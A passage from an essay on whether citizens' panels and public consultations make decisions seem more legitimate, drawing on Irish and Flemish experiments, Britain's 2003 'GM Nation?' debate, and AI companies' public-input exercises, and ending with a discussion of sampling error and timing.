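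| Rating | Ireland (0 to 10) | Flanders (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, advice followed | +0.96 | +0.64 |
| Fairness, advice rejected | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| Acceptance, advice followed | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Acceptance, advice rejected | +0.14 (could be chance) | −0.53 |
| Trust in government on the issue, advice followed | Not measured | +0.20 |
| Trust in government on the issue, advice rejected | Not measured | −0.26 |

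The top row for Ireland is the best evidence that a panel can make an unwelcome decision more legitimate. People in that row disagreed with both the decision and the panel, but they rated the process 0.37 standard deviations fairer than people who disagreed with a decision made without a panel. The gain came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, which is encouraging for AI because most Americans doubt that their government can regulate it well.

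The experiments found different effects when a government rejects the advice. Irish participants still thought the process slightly fairer than one without a panel, even though the panel had taken their side, while Flemish participants thought it less fair. Ireland has held several well-publicised assemblies, including one that preceded the 2018 vote to legalise abortion, and governments have adopted only some of their proposals. Irish people may therefore expect less of a panel, though neither team tested this.

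Partial adoption is the usual outcome, and in Flanders it did slight harm, lowering ratings by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics, in which governments carried out all the recommendations in about four cases out of ten, some in five and none in one. A rough calculation combines these shares with the Flemish results. The average effect on fairness would be

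0.4 × 0.64 + 0.5 × (−0.15 to −0.32) + 0.1 × (−0.64) = +0.03 to +0.12.

The same sum for trust in government gives −0.02 to −0.11. On these figures, a government that convened panels and treated their advice in the usual way would seem almost no fairer and would lose a little trust. France's climate convention went badly. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but according to Germann and colleagues the government rejected 53% of them and weakened or changed another 37%.

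A referendum raised perceived fairness more than any panel did. Irish participants rated the process 1.49 points fairer when the whole electorate made the final decision instead of parliament, even though the decision still went against them. Giving everyone some power over the decision seems to improve perceived fairness more than having a small group discuss it well.

### "GM Nation?"

Britain tried public engagement on a national scale in 2003, when the government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An independent board ran a six-week public debate called "GM Nation?" in June and July, on a budget of about £500,000. The board held six regional launch events, and councils, campaign groups and local societies organised hundreds of smaller meetings. Anyone could attend or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. The board expected people with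 strong views to turn out in large numbers, so it also recruited 77 people who were not particularly involved in the subject. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and met again.

Of those who returned the questionnaire, 86% were unhappy about eating GM food. The recruited groups began with less settled opinions. After two weeks, they were more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical ones, but also more worried about the risks. The board concluded that the more people engaged with GM, the more their attitudes hardened.

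A team of university researchers, including Poortinga and Pidgeon, independently evaluated the debate. They thought it was a valuable experiment, but that the organisers had too little time and money and the open meetings mostly attracted people who already cared about GM. In their survey of 1,363 people across Britain, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. About seven in ten had never heard of the debate. The debate had correctly found that the public was uneasy, but it had exaggerated how many people were firmly opposed.

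In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, said there was no scientific case for a blanket ban of GM crops. She approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions, but opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape because government field trials had found that growing them harmed farmland wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

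Many participants had suspected that the government had already made up its mind. Beckett's decision couldn't show whether they were right, because the field trial results, which came out only after the debate ended, were enough to explain it. Opponents of GM crops got much of what they wanted but couldn't tell whether the debate had contributed. The board's report listed strong mistrust of government and multinational companies among its main findings.

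### Is engagement just a politer way to persuade?

Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, asked in a 2006 essay whether public engagement was "hitting the notes, but missing the music". He argued that officials used to think the public lacked knowledge and now thought it lacked trust, so they offered dialogue as the cure. In both cases, he argued, they assumed the fault lay with the public and avoided asking whether their own conduct deserved trust.

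He also thought that engagement designed to produce trust undermines it. People who learn that a conversation was arranged to win their trust have a reason to withhold it. They decide for themselves whether to trust an institution, which can control only how trustworthy it is. Official exercises also tend to cover only risk, so the agenda leaves out people's questions about who needs a technology or who will profit from it.

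In *Does science communication have its goals wrong?*, a 2026 commentary in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Toomey and Elliott make a similar complaint about their own field. Researchers there have criticised the deficit model for decades, but Toomey and Elliott think many still assume that everyone will end up agreeing with scientists if the scientists listen humbly enough. They argue that researchers who assume this misread many disputes. For example, parents who hesitate over a vaccine may be asking about a child with an unusual illness, while the researchers are answering a question about the whole population.

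They want scientists to aim instead for "scientific empowerment", people's ability to use science to influence their own lives. This includes access to education and treatment, a sense that science is for people like them, and a part in decisions. In a future pandemic, for example, officials would consult economists and ethicists as well as epidemiologists, and explain which harms their models leave out.

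An obvious objection is that this would empower people who reject good evidence. Toomey and Elliott reply that persuasion has failed to stop scepticism about vaccines and climate change, and that empowered people would be better at recognising strong evidence. The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because scepticism might have spread further without persuasion, and Besley and Yeo cite substantial evidence that well-designed messages change beliefs. In the second, Toomey and Elliott return to a version of the hope they criticise, since they also expect people who have been treated well to come to accept the evidence.

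Hoping to persuade people is fine, but it becomes a problem when the person who wants a particular answer also runs the engagement exercise. Someone who fears extinction from AI can say so as a witness to a citizens' panel, and the panel can weigh this against what other witnesses say. If she organises the panel herself, she should decide beforehand what she would do if it voted to speed up AI, because if she would dismiss that result, she wants an endorsement rather than advice.

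### Who has asked the public about AI?

AI companies began asking the public for advice in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, which Tech Policy Press describes as drafting a constitution. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and found it about as capable as a model trained on the company's own, and less biased on a test of social stereotypes. Anthropic did not replace Claude's principles with the public's, but it later added one on disability rights that came from the exercise.

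That May, OpenAI announced ten $100,000 grants for teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It chose the theme and said the results would not be binding. In January 2024 it said it would set up a team to build on the projects. Both companies published what people wanted from AI, but apparently neither published whether taking part had changed anyone's trust in the company.

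Meta used a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without the discussion. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate such a poll. Its October 2023 forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the topic, the principles that should guide how chatbots treat users. Participants were open to many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed.

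This forum seems to be the only AI exercise that led to a study of trust in its sponsor. In *Rebuilding Trust?*, Kim, Dale and Tsoir compare changes in trust between participants and a control group, which is the right way to test whether taking part made the difference. Their conference abstract describes this method but reports no result.

More exercises followed between September 2024 and November 2025:

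- **Health care in Ireland.** A jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 at the invitation of IPPOSI, which represents patients' organisations, scientists and industry. It called for strong legislation on AI in health care, as The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports.
- **Meta's next forum.** Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how proactive and human-like AI agents should be, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).
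- **A poll on a real law.** In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. The organisers describe it in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.
- **An industry forum.** In November, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined the Stanford lab in consulting 503 people in India and the United States. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them.
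- **A Swiss assembly.** The same month, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals. Two universities, EPFL and Geneva, organised it, as described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The companies' questions take a good deal for granted. To answer "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?", people have to assume that companies will keep building agents. Wynne described this problem with official agendas. The Colorado poll gave people a more useful task because its questions came from choices that legislators faced.

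Evidence that any of the five changed a decision is hard to find. Meta at least acknowledged the problem after its 2023 forum. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and the lab arranged calls to tell past participants what Meta had done with their advice. None of the five appears to have reported whether participants trusted the organisers more afterwards. The Collective Intelligence Project ran a survey alongside the industry forum, but it asked how far people would trust AI agents, which measures trust in a product rather than in the organisers.

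Recent proposals for public engagement are more ambitious. An Irish parliamentary committee has twice recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI labs and national governments.

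Landemore's proposal would answer Karpf's question about who should set the pace of AI. But no government would be obliged to respond to an assembly that is independent of all of them. Welp reports in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* that Geneva's parliament cancelled an assembly planned for 2026, partly because the assembly lacked a clear mandate. Welp also doubts that such assemblies strengthen trust in institutions. If the Flemish results carry over, a world assembly whose advice the major AI powers ignored could leave people more cynical.

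### Can ordinary people do this well, and in time?

AI is a technical subject, and the public seems to accept that experts should have the larger say. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asked 2,519 Americans how to divide future debate about AI policy. On average, they gave 57% of it to science and 42% to the public's values. A panel can respect that division by leaving experts to estimate the probability that AI escapes human control. Organisers could give the panel the range of expert estimates, say from 0.1% to 20%, and ask what delay or cost it would accept at each level. Because the experts disagree, the panel would need to hear from both ends of the range.

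A small panel also can't measure public opinion accurately. For a view that half the population holds, the margin of error of a perfectly random sample of *n* people is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

The margin of error is about 15 percentage points for the 40 Swiss citizens and 20 for the 24 Irish jurors. A random panel of 40 also has a 13% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population (0.95⁴⁰), unless organisers reserve places for that group. In an experiment with 1,308 people, Germann found that a panel could make a decision seem much more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership mattered.

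A large number of responses doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of public opinion. The standard formula would give the 37,000 questionnaires from "GM Nation?" a margin of error of half a percentage point, but the results didn't reflect the country's views because people chose whether to take part. The evaluators' survey of 1,363 people was far more accurate. A sensible government would therefore use a survey to learn how many people hold a view, and a panel to learn what people think once they have heard the arguments.

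Organisers can steer a panel without anyone noticing, through the question, the briefing material and the choice of witnesses. An independent body could set the question, and companies and their critics could both check the briefing before the panel sees it. Terwel's second experiment suggests that this balance between companies and critics matters to onlookers too. The panel could also call its own witnesses and add questions. The sponsor should say in advance which decisions the advice could change, and set a date by which it will explain why it rejected any of the advice, because Slovic's students gave much less credit to a board that could only advise.

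For people who expect dangerous AI within a year or two, the hardest objection to public engagement is that it takes too long. The Irish jury sat for about four months, and recruiting people takes time as well. Using AI to run the discussions would be quicker but might put people off. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), an experiment with 1,850 Germans, found that people were less willing to join AI-facilitated discussions and expected them to be worse. On the other hand, companies don't stop while everyone else deliberates. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out that firms are already deploying agents, so somebody is deciding how much freedom those agents get.

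A government that believes it can't wait could pass a rule with an expiry date and convene a panel to advise on whether to renew it. People in Lind's experiment preferred speaking after a decision to not speaking at all, even though they could no longer change it. The panel could still influence the outcome, because the rule would lapse unless legislators voted to renew it.
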